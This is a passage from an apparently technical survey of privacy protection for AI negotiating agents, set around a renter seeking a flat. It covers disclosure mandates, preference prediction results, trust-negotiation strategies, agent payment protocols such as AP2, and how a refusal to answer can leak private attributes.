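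### Preferences that change during the negotiation

The user could have specified in advance some of the changes in what she is willing to reveal. She may not want to discuss her health with thirty landlords at the enquiry stage, but once she is taking a flat, she may want to ask its landlord for a rail in the bathroom. Her preference is the same throughout, and a rule can cover it by stating what the agent may reveal at each stage of the deal.

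A change of mind is harder to handle. Suppose she views a flat, loves it, and would now pay $1,750 for it or hand over a copy of her passport to have it held overnight. Nothing she wrote on Monday covers this. A counterparty can also cause such a change, for example by inventing a rival applicant. The agent can't tell whether her new instruction reflects what she wants or only the pressure she is under, and she may not know either. The usual answer is to obey her latest instruction, and for her limit that seems right, because the money is hers to spend. But she can't take back a passport number, so the agent should at least remind her of what she said before. How reliably agents follow a mandate that changes midway needs to be tested.

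### Rules about statements and worries about inferences

A user who instructs her agent "Don't tell the landlord I'm ill" wants to keep the landlord from finding out, but her rule only restricts what the agent says. To keep him from finding out with rules of this kind, she would have to foresee every remark from which he could work it out, and people are bad at this.

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which of eight attributes, such as age, income or occupation, a language model could infer from each. Participants identified the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing. Only 8% got all four of their texts right. They then tried to rewrite each text to hide the attribute. This worked in 28% of cases, against 50% for ChatGPT with a simple prompt. In one text, a taxi driver mentioned "driving" people around.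 A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still inferred the job. The texts were synthetic and not about the participants, who might have taken more care over their own secrets, although care wouldn't have helped those who didn't see the clue.

It would be better for the renter to say what the landlord must not learn and let her agent work out which remarks would reveal it. Her instructions would be shorter, but unlike with rules about statements, she would have to decide how much the landlord may suspect. In the earlier invented example, one applicant in twenty had a long-term illness. If 40% of those applicants ask about a lift, compared with 10% of the others, an applicant who asks has a 17% chance of being ill, up from 5%. The renter needs a lift, so her agent can't keep the landlord's estimate at exactly 5% unless it can find out about the lift some other way.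 She would have to decide whether 17% is acceptable, and hardly anyone thinks about their secrets as probabilities.

### Rules that reveal secrets, and secrets that belong to others

A user's instructions about what to keep private can also reveal private information. Someone who reads "never mention multiple sclerosis to a landlord" can infer her diagnosis, because few healthy people would think to write that rule. Even without seeing the instructions, the counterparty may guess that she is hiding something about her health if the agent stops to consult her on health questions but answers all others immediately.

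Part of the remedy is to write rules that anybody might have. "Never discuss the health of anyone in the household" protects her without revealing anything about her. Rules written by someone else for everyone are safer still, and APPEL's designers expected users mainly to import rulesets from others. In automated trust negotiation, whoever defines an attribute can supply a ready-made policy for it, which people without the attribute can also use.

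Many of the facts an agent holds are about someone other than the user. The renter's email contains her current landlord's phone number and, if her sister has offered to guarantee the rent, her sister's salary. In 40 of Guo and colleagues' 60 scenarios, the sender shared another person's information. Participants were much stricter in these. By the models' estimates, they would accept 15% to 25% of the messages that named the other person, compared with 53% to 68% of the messages in which senders named themselves, depending on the participant's need for privacy.

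On average, people in the sender's position drew the line in about the same place as those whose information it was. That is some reason to trust a user's judgement about her sister's salary, but the average is a weak guide to what any particular sister would want, since two people judging the same message from the same position disagreed on four versions in ten. Guo and colleagues argue that an agent's user should not have the only say over other people's information, but they leave open how an agent should settle a conflict. The agent can get the sister's permission to reveal a fact like her salary, but it can't get permission from every person who appears in an inbox.

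### Predicting her choices from past ones

If the user can't state her preferences, the agent could try to learn them from what she has allowed before. In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the 1,650 sets of answers to test this. They gave twelve language models up to six of a participant's past scenarios, with that person's answers, and asked them to predict the nine answers in a new scenario.

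| Model | Correct with no history | Correct with six past scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.87% | 72.45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.57% | 71.98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.85% | 68.10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.70% | 68.29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.34% | 57.77% |

A model that always predicted "yes" would have scored about 50%, so history helps, and the stronger models make better use of it. Models have improved since and might do better now. But an agent that was right 72.45% of the time on each of ten unrelated decisions would get all ten right in only 4% of negotiations. Everyday decisions are probably easier than the ones tested, which all involved a breach of some norm.

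The highest score a model could achieve is unknown. Participants answered in a single session and weren't asked the same questions again later, so the models' mistakes can't be separated from the participants' inconsistency. If people would change one in five answers when asked again, even a model that knew their settled preferences could be right at most about 89% of the time, because some of the answers it had to predict wouldn't reflect those preferences.

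The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. In 433 cases a model got all nine answers wrong. In 261 of these, the model predicted "no" all nine times when the person had said yes, a mistake that would lose an agent's user some convenience or perhaps a deal. In 64 it made the opposite mistake, which would have leaked information. Some of the unnecessary refusals came from models that gave general norms more weight than the person's record. For example, GPT-5.4 predicted that a participant who had accepted every version of a coach's message about an athlete's medical problem would reject them all, because coaches have a duty of confidentiality.

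Predicting users' decisions accurately may also be the wrong goal. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) collected 14,682 decisions from smartphone users about what apps could access, along with 307 short statements of their preferences. The models' decisions matched the majority's in up to 86% of cases. Using a person's own statement improved the match with that person's decisions, but following it strictly could make the results less safe, because users tend to grant too many permissions. The keyboard seller in Toronto did this when he chose "Allow Always", and an agent that learned from his choice would conclude that he didn't mind strangers having his address.

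To learn her habits, the agent also has to keep a record of her secrets and exceptions. The models that predict best usually run on a company's servers, so the record has to be sent there. Smaller models can run on her phone, but those in *CIDER* were noticeably worse at the task.

### Norms, points and questions

No method recovers the user's whole rule, so a designer has to combine several that each recover part of it. The agent also needs a default for everything the user hasn't mentioned. The most developed source of defaults is *contextual integrity*, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting. Five things describe a flow: the type of information, who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, and the terms on which it passes, such as "in confidence" or "only to check that she can pay".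 Sending a landlord a payslip for an affordability check fits the norms of renting. If the landlord passes it to a furniture shop, the recipient and the terms have changed, and the flow is no longer proper.

Norms take no effort from the user, reveal nothing about her and protect other people too. But *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that general norms miss what individuals want. In a comparison in *CIDER*, GPT-5.4's predictions for an individual did at least as well as the norm in 83% of cases. Norms leave a bigger gap for a negotiating agent, because they were made to protect people's privacy and not their bargaining position. It would be normal for the user to tell a landlord that her lease ends on 31 January, but doing so could cost her money. The agent therefore needs separate rules for strategic facts.

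Another approach is to put a number on each disclosure. In *Point-Based Trust* (2006), Yao, Frikken and colleagues had the counterparty assign points to each credential and require a minimum total, while the user gives each credential a score for how reluctant she is to show it. The software then finds the set that reaches the total at the lowest cost to her. Suppose that the landlord requires 100 points:

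| Credential | Landlord's points | Her reluctance |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's statement of minimum income | 60 | 3 |
| Reference from a former landlord | 40 | 2 |
| Letter from her employer | 50 | 8 |
| Passport | 50 | 9 |

The first two credentials reach 100 with a total privacy loss of 5. The qualifying pair with the next lowest loss, the bank's statement and the employer's letter, totals 11. Yao and colleagues also designed a way to find the combination with the lowest loss without either side showing the other its numbers.

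Points work well when several credentials would do the same job and she only has to say which she would rather show. Using them as a budget for any disclosure is riskier. Adding up scores assumes that each fact does the same harm whatever else the landlord knows, and that assumption has already failed for her job title and her employer's name. Scoring pairs of facts would help, but 20 facts make 190 pairs. The gift-card experiment is also a reason not to read much into the numbers, since the price people put on their privacy depended on which card they were holding. And a budget implies that the agent could reveal a diagnosis if it withheld enough minor facts, a trade she may not accept at all.

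The remaining method is to ask her. Let *q* be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *H* the harm a wrong guess would do her, and *k* the burden of interrupting her, with *H* and *k* both in dollars. The agent should ask if *qH* > *k*. With the best accuracy in *CIDER*, *q* is about 0.28, so if *k* is $1, the agent should ask whenever *H* is more than about $3.60. Many questions pass that threshold, and *k* isn't constant. As Meta's executives warned, people who have to approve everything start to approve by reflex, and then the agent learns little from their answers.

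It is therefore better to ask most of the questions in one sitting, before negotiations with a landlord begin. Users may resist even that. Participants in *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) were more willing to let AI agents clean up information they had already shared than to let them protect it beforehand. Cleaning up afterward may work for old social media posts, but an agent can't make a landlord forget the user's limit.

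### A mandate for the renter

For the flat, a usable mandate might look like this.

The agent may reveal without asking:

- that she wants a one-bedroom flat, and would sign for two years in return for a lower rent;
- that she wants to move in around the start of February;
- how she ranks features such as flooring and parking, without dollar values;
- that she has another offer, if she has one;
- her first name at the enquiry stage, and her full name and phone number once she has agreed to a viewing;
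- that she earns at least $4,500 a month, when the landlord checks her income.

The agent must ask before revealing:

- her payslips, exact income or employer;
- her passport number, and then only at signing, to someone who has proved that he can let the flat;
- anything about another person, who must agree as well;
- anything that this mandate doesn't mention. If she hasn't replied by the time the landlord wants an answer, the agent doesn't reveal it.

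The agent must never reveal:

- the most she would pay;
- when her present lease ends or whether she has alternatives, until both sides have signed, except that it may mention a real offer;
- anything about the health of anyone in the household. If this has to come up, she will raise it herself.

The "never" list also covers remarks that would let the landlord work these things out, unless the agent needs them to do its job. For instance, it can ask about the lift together with the heating, laundry and parking rather than on its own. Only she can take an item off the list, whatever discount the landlord offers, and the agent should show her the old instruction before it accepts the new one.

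The mandate's line about things it doesn't mention covers nearly all of the 524 million cells, and she will discover some of the gaps only when a landlord finds them. For example, he may well ask for a reference from her present landlord. This is a normal request, and she may agree without a second thought. Her present landlord may be glad to help, and could mention on the phone that she has to be out by 31 January.

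## Making the other side prove itself first: trust negotiation step by step

The renter's mandate lets her agent give out her passport number only to someone who has proved that he can let the flat. Anyone can type "I'm the landlord", so the agent needs better proof before it sends anything. The landlord may be cautious too, because a stranger who answers his advert could be collecting documents to commit fraud.

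In *Automated Trust Negotiation* (2000), Winsborough, Seamons and Jones designed a procedure for building trust between strangers. Existing methods mostly assumed that the two sides already knew each other, for example because the customer had an account. Systems that used credentials left the user to decide which ones to send to an unfamiliar service, without helping her judge whether to trust it with them. In the new procedure, software makes that decision by applying a separate access policy to each credential, just as a website controls who can see a members' page.

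### Credentials and the rules that guard them

The issuer of a credential signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the issuer's public key. The credential also contains its owner's public key, so the owner can prove it is hers by answering a challenge that requires the matching secret key. A landlord who received the renter's income credential therefore couldn't use it to pose as her, although he could still read it.

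Credentials can form chains. The city might sign a letting agency's licence, and the agency might sign a statement that a particular program acts for it. If the renter's agent trusts the city, it can check both signatures and accept that it is dealing with the agency.

An *access policy* is a logical condition on what the other side has shown. In an example from Yu, Winslett and Seamons, in *Interoperable Strategies in Automated Trust Negotiation* (2001), a landscape designer wants to order plants from a nursery without paying sales tax. With an arrow for "requires", the policies are:

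- order ← (credit card or nursery account) and reseller's licence
- credit card ← membership of the Better Business Bureau
- reseller's licence ← nothing
- Better Business Bureau membership ← nothing

The designer has no account with the nursery, so she has to pay by credit card. Her software won't send the card details until the nursery proves that it belongs to the Bureau. The nursery will prove this to anybody.

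A policy can usefully require the other side to show a credential, but not to lack one, because each side chooses what to show. Suppose the renter's policy were to show her income to any landlord who has never been fined for misusing tenants' data. A landlord who had been fined would not mention it. She would have to require proof of a clean record instead, such as a recent certificate from the regulator.

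### The rental, message by message

Suppose the city licenses landlords, and each licence names the flats its holder may let. The landlord shows his licence to anyone. He accepts applications only from people who have proved that they earn at least $4,500 a month. The user has a credential from her bank that proves this, and her agent shows it only to someone with a licence for the flat in question. The negotiation then runs as follows:

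1. The user's agent applies for the flat.
2. The landlord's agent replies that an application requires proof of income.
3. The user's agent replies that proof of income requires a letting licence for this flat.
4. The landlord's agent sends the licence. The user's agent checks the city's signature, the expiry date and the address of the flat, and makes the landlord's agent prove that the licence is its own side's.
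5. The user's agent sends the income credential.
6. The landlord's agent checks the bank's signature and accepts the application.

Yu and colleagues call a series of disclosures *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ a *safe disclosure sequence* if each item is unlocked when its holder discloses it. An item is unlocked if the credentials the other side has already shown satisfy its access policy. The negotiation succeeds if the last item, *C*ₙ, is what was originally requested. In the rental, the sequence is the licence, the income credential and then the accepted application, and sending the income credential before the licence would not be safe.

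"Safe" here means only that neither side discloses a credential in breach of its own policies. The landlord may still learn something from a refusal, or from message 3, which suggests that the user has an income credential to protect.

### How much to send, and when

Within the limits set by the policies, an agent's *strategy* determines what it sends, in what order, and when it gives up. Winsborough and colleagues analysed two such strategies.

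With the *eager* strategy, the two agents take turns sending every credential they have unlocked, requested or not. Each batch may unlock more on the other side, and they stop when there is nothing new to send. If the side with fewer credentials has *n* of them, this takes at most 2(*n* + 1) messages, and it succeeds whenever any safe disclosure sequence exists. An eager agent also reveals nothing about a credential until the other side has satisfied the policy protecting it. But the strategy can disclose credentials the other side doesn't need. For example, if the renter's policy lets anyone see her library card, her agent will send it to the landlord's agent even if it has no bearing on the rental.

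With the *parsimonious* strategy, the agents begin by exchanging only requests. Each request asks for whatever would unlock the credentials that the previous request asked for, until an agent receives a request that it can meet with credentials it would show to anyone. From then on success is certain, and the agents work back through the requests, sending just enough credentials to meet each one. If they never reach that point, neither side has sent any credentials. The negotiation takes at most 4*n* + 5 messages.

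In the worked example, a manufacturer books a shipment from Hong Kong to Vancouver. The eager agents needed six messages and the parsimonious agents eight, and in both cases each side showed every credential it had. All the credentials happened to be relevant, so the example doesn't show the benefit of the parsimonious strategy, which is that it avoids revealing irrelevant ones.

Even a parsimonious agent can send more credentials than necessary. Suppose a service requires either credentials *a* and *d* or credentials *b* and *c*. The client would show *a* or *b* to anyone, but *c* requires credential *x* from the server and *d* requires *y*. The server will send one of *x* and *y* in return for either *a* or *b*. If the client starts with *a* and gets *x*, it has to send *b* and *c* as well, for a total of three credentials when two would have been enough. Starting with *b* would have avoided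 this only if the server had still replied with *x*, and the client has to choose before it knows which credential the server will send.

Yu and colleagues added two strategies in which agents exchange policies along with credentials. An agent using *TrustBuilder-Simple* sends everything it has unlocked and the policies for everything still locked. An agent using *TrustBuilder-Relevant* leaves out whatever is irrelevant to the request. A credential is relevant if it appears in the policy for the requested item or in the policy for another relevant credential.

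| Strategy | What it reveals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | Credentials nobody needs, but nothing about locked ones | Few messages and little computation |
| Parsimonious | No credentials unless success is certain, but its requests hint at what it holds | More messages, and working out the requests can be slow |
| TrustBuilder-Simple | Credentials nobody needs, and policies that show what else it holds | Long messages, but little computation |
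| TrustBuilder-Relevant | Relevant credentials and policies, even if the negotiation then fails | Some extra work to check relevance |

The parsimonious strategy and TrustBuilder-Relevant would both produce the six messages of the rental example. They differ if the landlord also requires a reference, which the user would show to anyone, but turns out to have no licence. An agent using TrustBuilder-Relevant sends the reference straight away and gets nothing for it, while a parsimonious agent keeps it. For a renter who may apply for thirty flats, avoiding such needless disclosures seems worth a few extra messages between programs.

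However, the parsimonious strategy depends on good faith, because an agent whose request has been met must then deliver what it promised in return. A landlord's agent could collect the user's income credential and never accept her application, and her policy would not prevent this because it ensures only that the landlord has a licence.

### When two strategies don't fit together

Suppose the renter's agent is eager and the landlord's is parsimonious. Her agent applies and sends her library card. His agent asks for proof of income but sends no credentials. An eager agent looks only at credentials, so hers finds nothing new in the reply and gives up, even though the landlord would have shown his licence to anyone.

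According to Yu and colleagues, no two of the strategies proposed before 2001 worked together, because each made its own assumptions about what messages would contain. Strangers can hardly agree on a strategy in advance, and they may have good reasons to prefer different ones, so Yu and colleagues fixed the form of the messages and left the choice of content as free as possible. A message can contain credentials, policies or the thing requested, and an empty message ends the negotiation. An agent may not send the same item twice or send a locked item. It can answer that a credential is unavailable only if the credential appears in a policy the other side has sent, and this answer can mean either that the agent doesn't have the credential or that it will never show it.

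They then worked out how little an agent can say without causing a needless failure. They drew each possible route to success as a tree, with the requested item at the root and, below each item, a smallest set of credentials that would unlock it. The rental has a single tree, with the application at the root, the income credential below it and the licence below that. As long as some tree might still lead to success, each message has to give the other side something to act on. Message 3 does this by naming the licence. If the user's agent had replied only "not yet", the landlord's agent wouldn't have known what to send.

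Yu and colleagues proved that any two strategies that always disclose at least this much will succeed together whenever a safe disclosure sequence exists. These strategies form a family that can't be made larger, because any strategy that works with all of them already belongs to it. An agent can switch between strategies in the family during a negotiation, for example by starting cautiously and sending more freely once the landlord has shown his licence.

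This result assumed that agents can show their policies to anyone, but some policies reveal sensitive information themselves. *Supporting structured credentials and sensitive policies through interoperable strategies* (Yu, Winslett and Seamons, 2003) extended the theory to such policies. *A Unified Scheme for Resource Protection in Automated Trust Negotiation* (Yu and Winslett, 2003) proposed guarding each policy with a policy of its own. In one of its examples, a website shows a project's documents to anyone with an employee ID from Microsoft or IBM. Publishing that rule would reveal that the two companies are working together, so the site says only that visitors need an employee ID and must meet a further condition, which it keeps hidden.

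Hidden conditions weaken the guarantee of success. If an agent can't see a condition that it is able to meet, it can be sure of meeting it only by sending everything it has unlocked, including the library card. Yu and Winslett think it reasonable to let some negotiations fail instead. They also suspected that the biggest obstacle to wide use of such systems was getting people to write policies and keep them up to date. The renter had the same difficulty with her mandate.

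### A deadlock

Now suppose that the landlord's licence shows his home address, so he wants to show it only to people who could afford the flat. The policies become:

- income credential ← letting licence
- letting licence ← income credential

Each side is reasonable, but each waits for the other. No strategy that respects these policies can complete the deal, because a safe disclosure sequence has to start with a credential that its holder would show to anyone, and neither side has one here. Two eager agents would send nothing and stop. Two parsimonious agents would ask each other for the same two credentials until they reached their limit on messages.

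Winsborough and colleagues point out that deadlock is likely if the user guards all her credentials with the same demand, because her agent will answer every request with the same counter-request. Separate policies help because an agent can disclose a harmless credential first to unlock a more sensitive one from the other side.

The easiest way out of the licence deadlock is a credential that reveals less. If the city issued a version of the licence without the home address, the landlord could show that version to everyone. Cryptographic methods can also resolve some deadlocks by letting the two sides check each other without either going first. Otherwise, one side has to relax its policy. The user's policy expresses her wishes, so the agent should ask her before relaxing it.

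Winsborough and colleagues suggested that an agent could consider urgency when deciding what to volunteer or request. That would be risky for this renter. If her agent demands a licence in December but stops asking for one in the last week of January, the landlord can guess when her lease ends.

### What changes when the agents use ordinary language

A language-model agent can follow the same order. It can ask for the licence before sending the income credential, and leave the checks to conventional code, which doesn't respond to persuasion. Computing time is hardly an obstacle. Winsborough and colleagues' prototype took 8 to 14 seconds to complete a successful eager negotiation on a 400 MHz desktop computer.

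Free text is a bigger problem. In the original systems, a message could contain only certain kinds of item, so a program that kept a credential locked did not disclose its contents. A language model can keep the bank's credential locked and still write "she earns $4,800, so that won't be a problem". The landlord's agent can write that its licence is "on file with the city" and ask to move on. To restore the old guarantee, a designer has to apply the access policy to the fact as well as to the document that proves it.

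Many of the facts in a negotiation also have no certificate. No one signs a statement that the user's lease ends on 31 January or that she prefers new flooring to a parking space. Her agent can still withhold such facts until the landlord shows his licence, but this does little to protect strategic facts. A licence is a reason to trust the landlord with a payslip, because it suggests that he is who he claims to be and has a proper use for it. But he would still raise the rent if he knew the most she would pay. Trust negotiation therefore suits sensitive facts and required ones, and the agent should withhold her limit even from a licensed landlord.

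Another problem is the lack of issuers. The rental example needs a city that signs licences in a form software can check, and a bank that signs statements of minimum income. Both sides also have to accept each other's issuers. Where landlords don't need a licence, the agent would have to ask for something else, such as proof of ownership from a land registry, but many private landlords have no signed digital version of that either.

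### What current protocols let an agent check

Companies have recently built many tools for exchanging signed statements between agents, mostly for payments. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. In version 0.2, described in the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the seller signs a "checkout" that lists the goods and the price. The user approves the purchase on a screen that no language model controls, or approves conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a list of permitted sellers. AP2 calls the signed authorisation a "mandate", but it is narrower than the renter's mandate because it covers only what to buy and how to pay.

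The design assumes that no one can reliably prevent *prompt injection*, in which outside text hijacks a model's behaviour, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking. The agent also shows only the relevant parts of an authorisation. If the user has approved five shops, for example, the shop that makes the sale needn't see the other four names.

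Most of these checks protect the seller and the payment companies. The documentation explains how they can verify that the user authorised the purchase, but it doesn't explain how the shopping agent can check the seller's credentials. AP2 identifies a seller by an ID, a name and, optionally, a website. The seller's signature shows that nobody has altered the offer, not that the seller holds a licence or will look after a customer's documents. AP2 leaves it to other protocols to establish which agents are trustworthy, and its current version doesn't cover one shopping agent delegating to another.

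AP2 can also reveal a user's spending limit to the seller. When an agent buys without the user present, the payment processor may check the price against the maximum she approved, and AP2 allows a seller to be its own processor. In the documentation's example, a user authorises up to $200 for shoes that cost $199. A seller that processed this payment itself could see the $200. It would already have signed the price by then, but it would know her maximum the next time she came to buy.

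Related work mostly addresses other problems. Under the specification for the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a companion standard for online shopping, the buyer's side signs a copy of the terms that already includes the seller's signature. PayPal says AP2 relies at first on curated lists of approved participants, and later on internet standards such as proof that a company controls its web domain. Proof of domain control would help against impostors, but a fraudster can own a domain too. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says today's payment systems lack support for delegated authority, lasting, machine-readable consent, and evidence of what the user intended. These all help a seller trust a buyer's agent, but they don't tell the renter's agent whether to trust the landlord.

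Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey several more of these protocols in *SoK*. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, provides for verifying an agent's identity, limiting its spending and revoking its authority. The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, lets agents pay for online services as they use them, and was the most mature of the group in early 2026. Under the Agent Commerce Protocol, from the company Virtuals, the two agents sign an agreement, a third party holds the money, and an evaluating agent decides whether the seller has delivered. This could get the renter her deposit back if the flat didn't exist, but it couldn't undo the disclosure of her payslip.

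So for now, the renter's agent will probably have to do some of the checking by older means, such as looking the landlord up in a public register and writing to the address listed there instead of the one he gave in the chat. If he isn't in any register, her agent can still discuss the flat, the rent and the move-in month, and ask her before going further.

The buyer of a second-hand keyboard is harder to check, because no authority issues credentials for buying keyboards. The seller's agent could require payment instead, with the policy "address ← payment received". That would have given Robb only a little protection, since the price of his keyboard is not much to pay for a stranger's address.

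## Answering requests so that a refusal does not give the secret away

When the renter's agent answered the request for proof of income by asking for a letting licence, it hinted that she had the proof. This did her no harm because she was about to show it anyway. But the same kind of reply can expose a fact she wants to keep private.

*Safety in Automated Trust Negotiation* (Winsborough and Li, 2006) illustrates the problem with two people, Bob and Alice. Bob has a credential from the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, which proves that he has a low income. It gets him a free living will from a charity, and his software shows it only to organisations that prove they are registered nonprofits. Alice has no such credential. Both visit SwampLand.com, an unfamiliar property site, and ask about its listings. SwampLand's software asks each of them to prove a low income, although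 the site has no good reason to ask. Bob's software replies that SwampLand must first prove it is a nonprofit. Alice's negotiation fails because her software has no condition to send. Early systems attached policies only to credentials that people actually had.

SwampLand can now infer that Bob has a low income, even though his software never released the credential that would prove it. It can also infer that Alice doesn't have a low income, which she may not have wanted to reveal either. Both inferences are reliable because the two programs followed the procedure honestly.

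### How much a refusal reveals

Bob's software could refuse to discuss his income at all. How much that would tell SwampLand depends on how often other visitors refuse.

Suppose 10% of visitors have a low income, and 80% of them refuse to discuss their income, compared with 20% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 visitors, 80 with a low income and 180 others refuse. A visitor who refuses therefore has an 80 in 260 chance of having a low income, or 31%. If everyone refused, the chance would stay at 10%.

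The general rule is

odds after a refusal = odds before × *r*₁/*r*₀,

where *r*₁ is the share of people with the attribute who refuse and *r*₀ is the share of people without it who do. In the example, the odds go from 1 to 9 up to 4 to 9. Only the ratio matters. If 8% of poor visitors refused and 2% of the others, a refusal would still raise the chance to 31%, so refusing rarely is no protection in itself.

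Refusing at random doesn't help much either. If each agent made a new random choice every time with those 80% and 20% chances, a visitor who refused three times in a row would have an 88% chance of being poor. An agent should decide once how to treat a topic and keep to it. It also has to keep the ratio at 1 for everything else the counterparty can observe, including its response time.

### Acknowledgement policies

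Winsborough and Li, in *Towards Practical Automated Trust Negotiation* (2002), proposed protecting whether a user has an attribute, as well as the document that proves it. An *acknowledgement policy* sets out what the counterparty must prove before finding out. People can adopt one even if they don't have the attribute.

Suppose Alice and Bob both adopt this policy:

- whether I have a low income ← registered nonprofit

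When SwampLand asks about their incomes, both programs ask it to prove it is a nonprofit. It can't, so it learns only that both visitors treat their income as private. Bob can still get his living will, because the charity can prove it is a nonprofit.

The renter could use the same kind of policy for her health. Suppose the city runs an accessible-housing scheme, and she has a certificate that would qualify her for it. Her agent could discuss anyone's health or disability only with the scheme. If an ordinary landlord asked about illness, the agent would tell him about this policy. A healthy renter's agent with the same policy would give the same answer.

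A user needs to adopt a policy of refusing questions about a private matter before she has anything to hide. Winsborough and Li (2002), in *Protecting Sensitive Attributes in Automated Trust Negotiation*, point out that if someone starts protecting a private matter only when their situation changes, the new protection suggests that the change was for the worse. If a tenant's agent answered health questions freely last year but refuses them this year, her landlord can guess that her health has declined.

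### Asking about something else

A counterparty that can't get an answer about one attribute can ask about another that is linked to it. In an example from the same paper, Alice reveals whether she is a student at StateU only to members of the Better Business Bureau. StateU lets each campus's registrar decide who is a student. A company outside the Bureau could therefore find out whether Alice is a student by asking whether a registrar lists her.

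Links like this allow four inferences. The two marked with an asterisk work only if StateU has no other way of recognising students.

| What the company learns | What it can infer | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The registrar lists Alice | She is a StateU student | Forward positive |
| The registrar doesn't list her | She isn't a StateU student* | Forward negative |
| She is a StateU student | The registrar lists her* | Backward positive |
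| She isn't a StateU student | The registrar doesn't list her | Backward negative |

To block the forward inferences, Alice's agent protects the registrar's list at least as strictly as it protects her student status. To block the backward inferences, the agent enforces two policies before it answers a company that asks whether she is a student. It first enforces the policy for that question, then turns the question into one about the registrar's list and enforces the policy for the list.

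For this to work, the agent has to know about the links even for attributes its user doesn't have. Winsborough and Li recommend that it collect these links before negotiating. Looking them up during the conversation takes time and creates network traffic. A counterparty that notices either might guess that the attribute is new to the agent, which suggests that the user doesn't have it.

For the renter, the link might be a parking permit that the city gives only to people with a certified mobility problem. Her agent should guard the answer to "Will you be bringing a permit?" as closely as the answer to a question about her health. The agent can find this link in the city's written rules, but it can't look up whether people who ask about lifts are more likely to be ill, because nobody has written that down.

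Combinations of facts are harder to protect than single facts. Winsborough and Li don't allow an acknowledgement policy to cover a combination, such as the renter's job title together with her employer's name. To enforce such a policy, her agent would have to remember every earlier question, and even then two letting agencies could each ask for one fact and share the answers. If the combination is sensitive, she has to protect at least one of the two facts by itself.

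A counterparty can also narrow down a private value by asking about it at different thresholds. The landlord's agent might request proof that the renter earns at least $4,500 a month, then $4,700, then $4,900. If her agent complies until it no longer can, the landlord learns that she earns between $4,700 and $4,900. Ten questions that each halved the range would determine any income below $10,000 to within $10. Winsborough and Li describe an early defence in which the agent ignores the requested value when it decides how to respond. The renter's agent could offer proof of $4,500, three times the advertised rent, whatever figure the landlord named.

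### Counterparties that are entitled to ask

All these defences guard against someone who can't satisfy the user's policies. A licensed landlord can satisfy many of those policies, and may then ask for much more than he needs.

An *honest-but-curious* party follows the negotiation protocol but tries to learn as much as possible from it. In *A Generalized Honest-But-Curious Trust Negotiation Strategy for Harvesting Credentials*, Olson, Rosulek and Winslett (2007) found that such a party can systematically collect information about every credential it is entitled to see, whether or not the credential is relevant to the deal. They also proved that the protocol of Yu, Winslett and Seamons, which lets parties using different strategies negotiate with each other, can't limit disclosure to what the counterparty needs to know. Similar attacks work against two other approaches, including Winsborough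 and Li's.

A policy states what the counterparty wants, but the agent cannot check whether he needs it. If the renter's rules allow her agent to show her student card, union card and proof of income to any licensed landlord, a landlord can require all three for an application, and the agent will send them.

The agent could compare each request with a list of what such a deal normally involves. Leithead, Nejdl and colleagues proposed such lists in *How to Exploit Ontologies in Trust Negotiation*, with each specific type of deal inheriting the entries of the general type above it. In their example, a genuine bank asks a home-loan applicant for a credit card. The bank meets the applicant's conditions for seeing one, but the agent declines because the list for home loans includes items such as credit rating and employment history but not a credit card. The bank doesn't learn whether the applicant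 has a card, because the agent would decline either way.

Someone has to write these lists and keep them fair, and a landlords' association would probably write a longer one than a tenants' union. Even so, writing a list for each type of deal is much less work than writing a rule for every fact and recipient. It also comes close to applying contextual integrity, since the list records which information flows are normal in a particular setting.

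An agent's conditions, such as the website's rule about Microsoft and IBM employees, can also reveal private information. Leithead and colleagues suggest asking for a more general credential, such as any company's ID, and checking the details privately. The renter's agent should likewise set a condition about "health" in general, without naming the illness.

### A definition of safety

Information can escape in so many ways that a designer needs a way to check that none has been missed. The old definition of a safe disclosure sequence isn't enough, because Bob's software satisfied it and still leaked information. Winsborough and Li's replacement covers everything the counterparty can observe in the negotiation, not only the credentials exchanged.

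Let *E* be the user's set of credentials, and let *T*(*e*) be the attributes that a credential *e* proves. Let *M* be the counterparty, including any accomplices and all the credentials they hold between them. Let *U* be the set of attributes whose acknowledgement policies *M* can't satisfy. The credentials that the user could safely release to *M* are those that prove nothing in *U*:

*R*(*E*, *U*) = {*e* ∈ *E* : *T*(*e*) ∩ *U* = ∅}.

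Now take a second user with the same policies but a different set of credentials, *E′*. A strategy is *credential-combination hiding* if, for every such pair of users and every *M*,

*R*(*E*, *U*) = *R*(*E′*, *U*) ⇒ *M* gets identical replies from both users, whatever it sends.

So if two users differ only in what *M* isn't entitled to know about, *M* can't tell them apart. This property is a form of *indistinguishability*. (The formal definition also gives both users the same public key, because otherwise *M* could tell them apart by that.)

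In the SwampLand case, *U* contains low-income status. Bob has one credential, which SwampLand isn't entitled to see, and Alice has none, so both sets of releasable credentials are empty. A safe strategy must therefore give SwampLand the same replies from Alice as from Bob, whatever series of questions it asks. The strategy Bob's software used fails this requirement at the first question.

Winsborough and Li rejected two weaker definitions. The weaker of the two requires only that *M* can't determine whether the user has any particular attribute in *U*. It would let *M* discover that someone has a credential from either the CIA or the NSA, as long as *M* couldn't tell which, and that alone could be dangerous.

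The other requires that every combination of attributes in *U* remain possible to *M*. But a combination can remain possible and still become very unlikely. Suppose 10% of people have a low income, with 9.9% proving it with a common credential and the other 0.1% using a rare one. A strategy that let SwampLand rule out the common credential would leave low income possible but cut its probability from 10% to about 0.1%. Credential-combination hiding prevents this because it doesn't let *M* rule out any set of credentials that *M* isn't entitled to know about.

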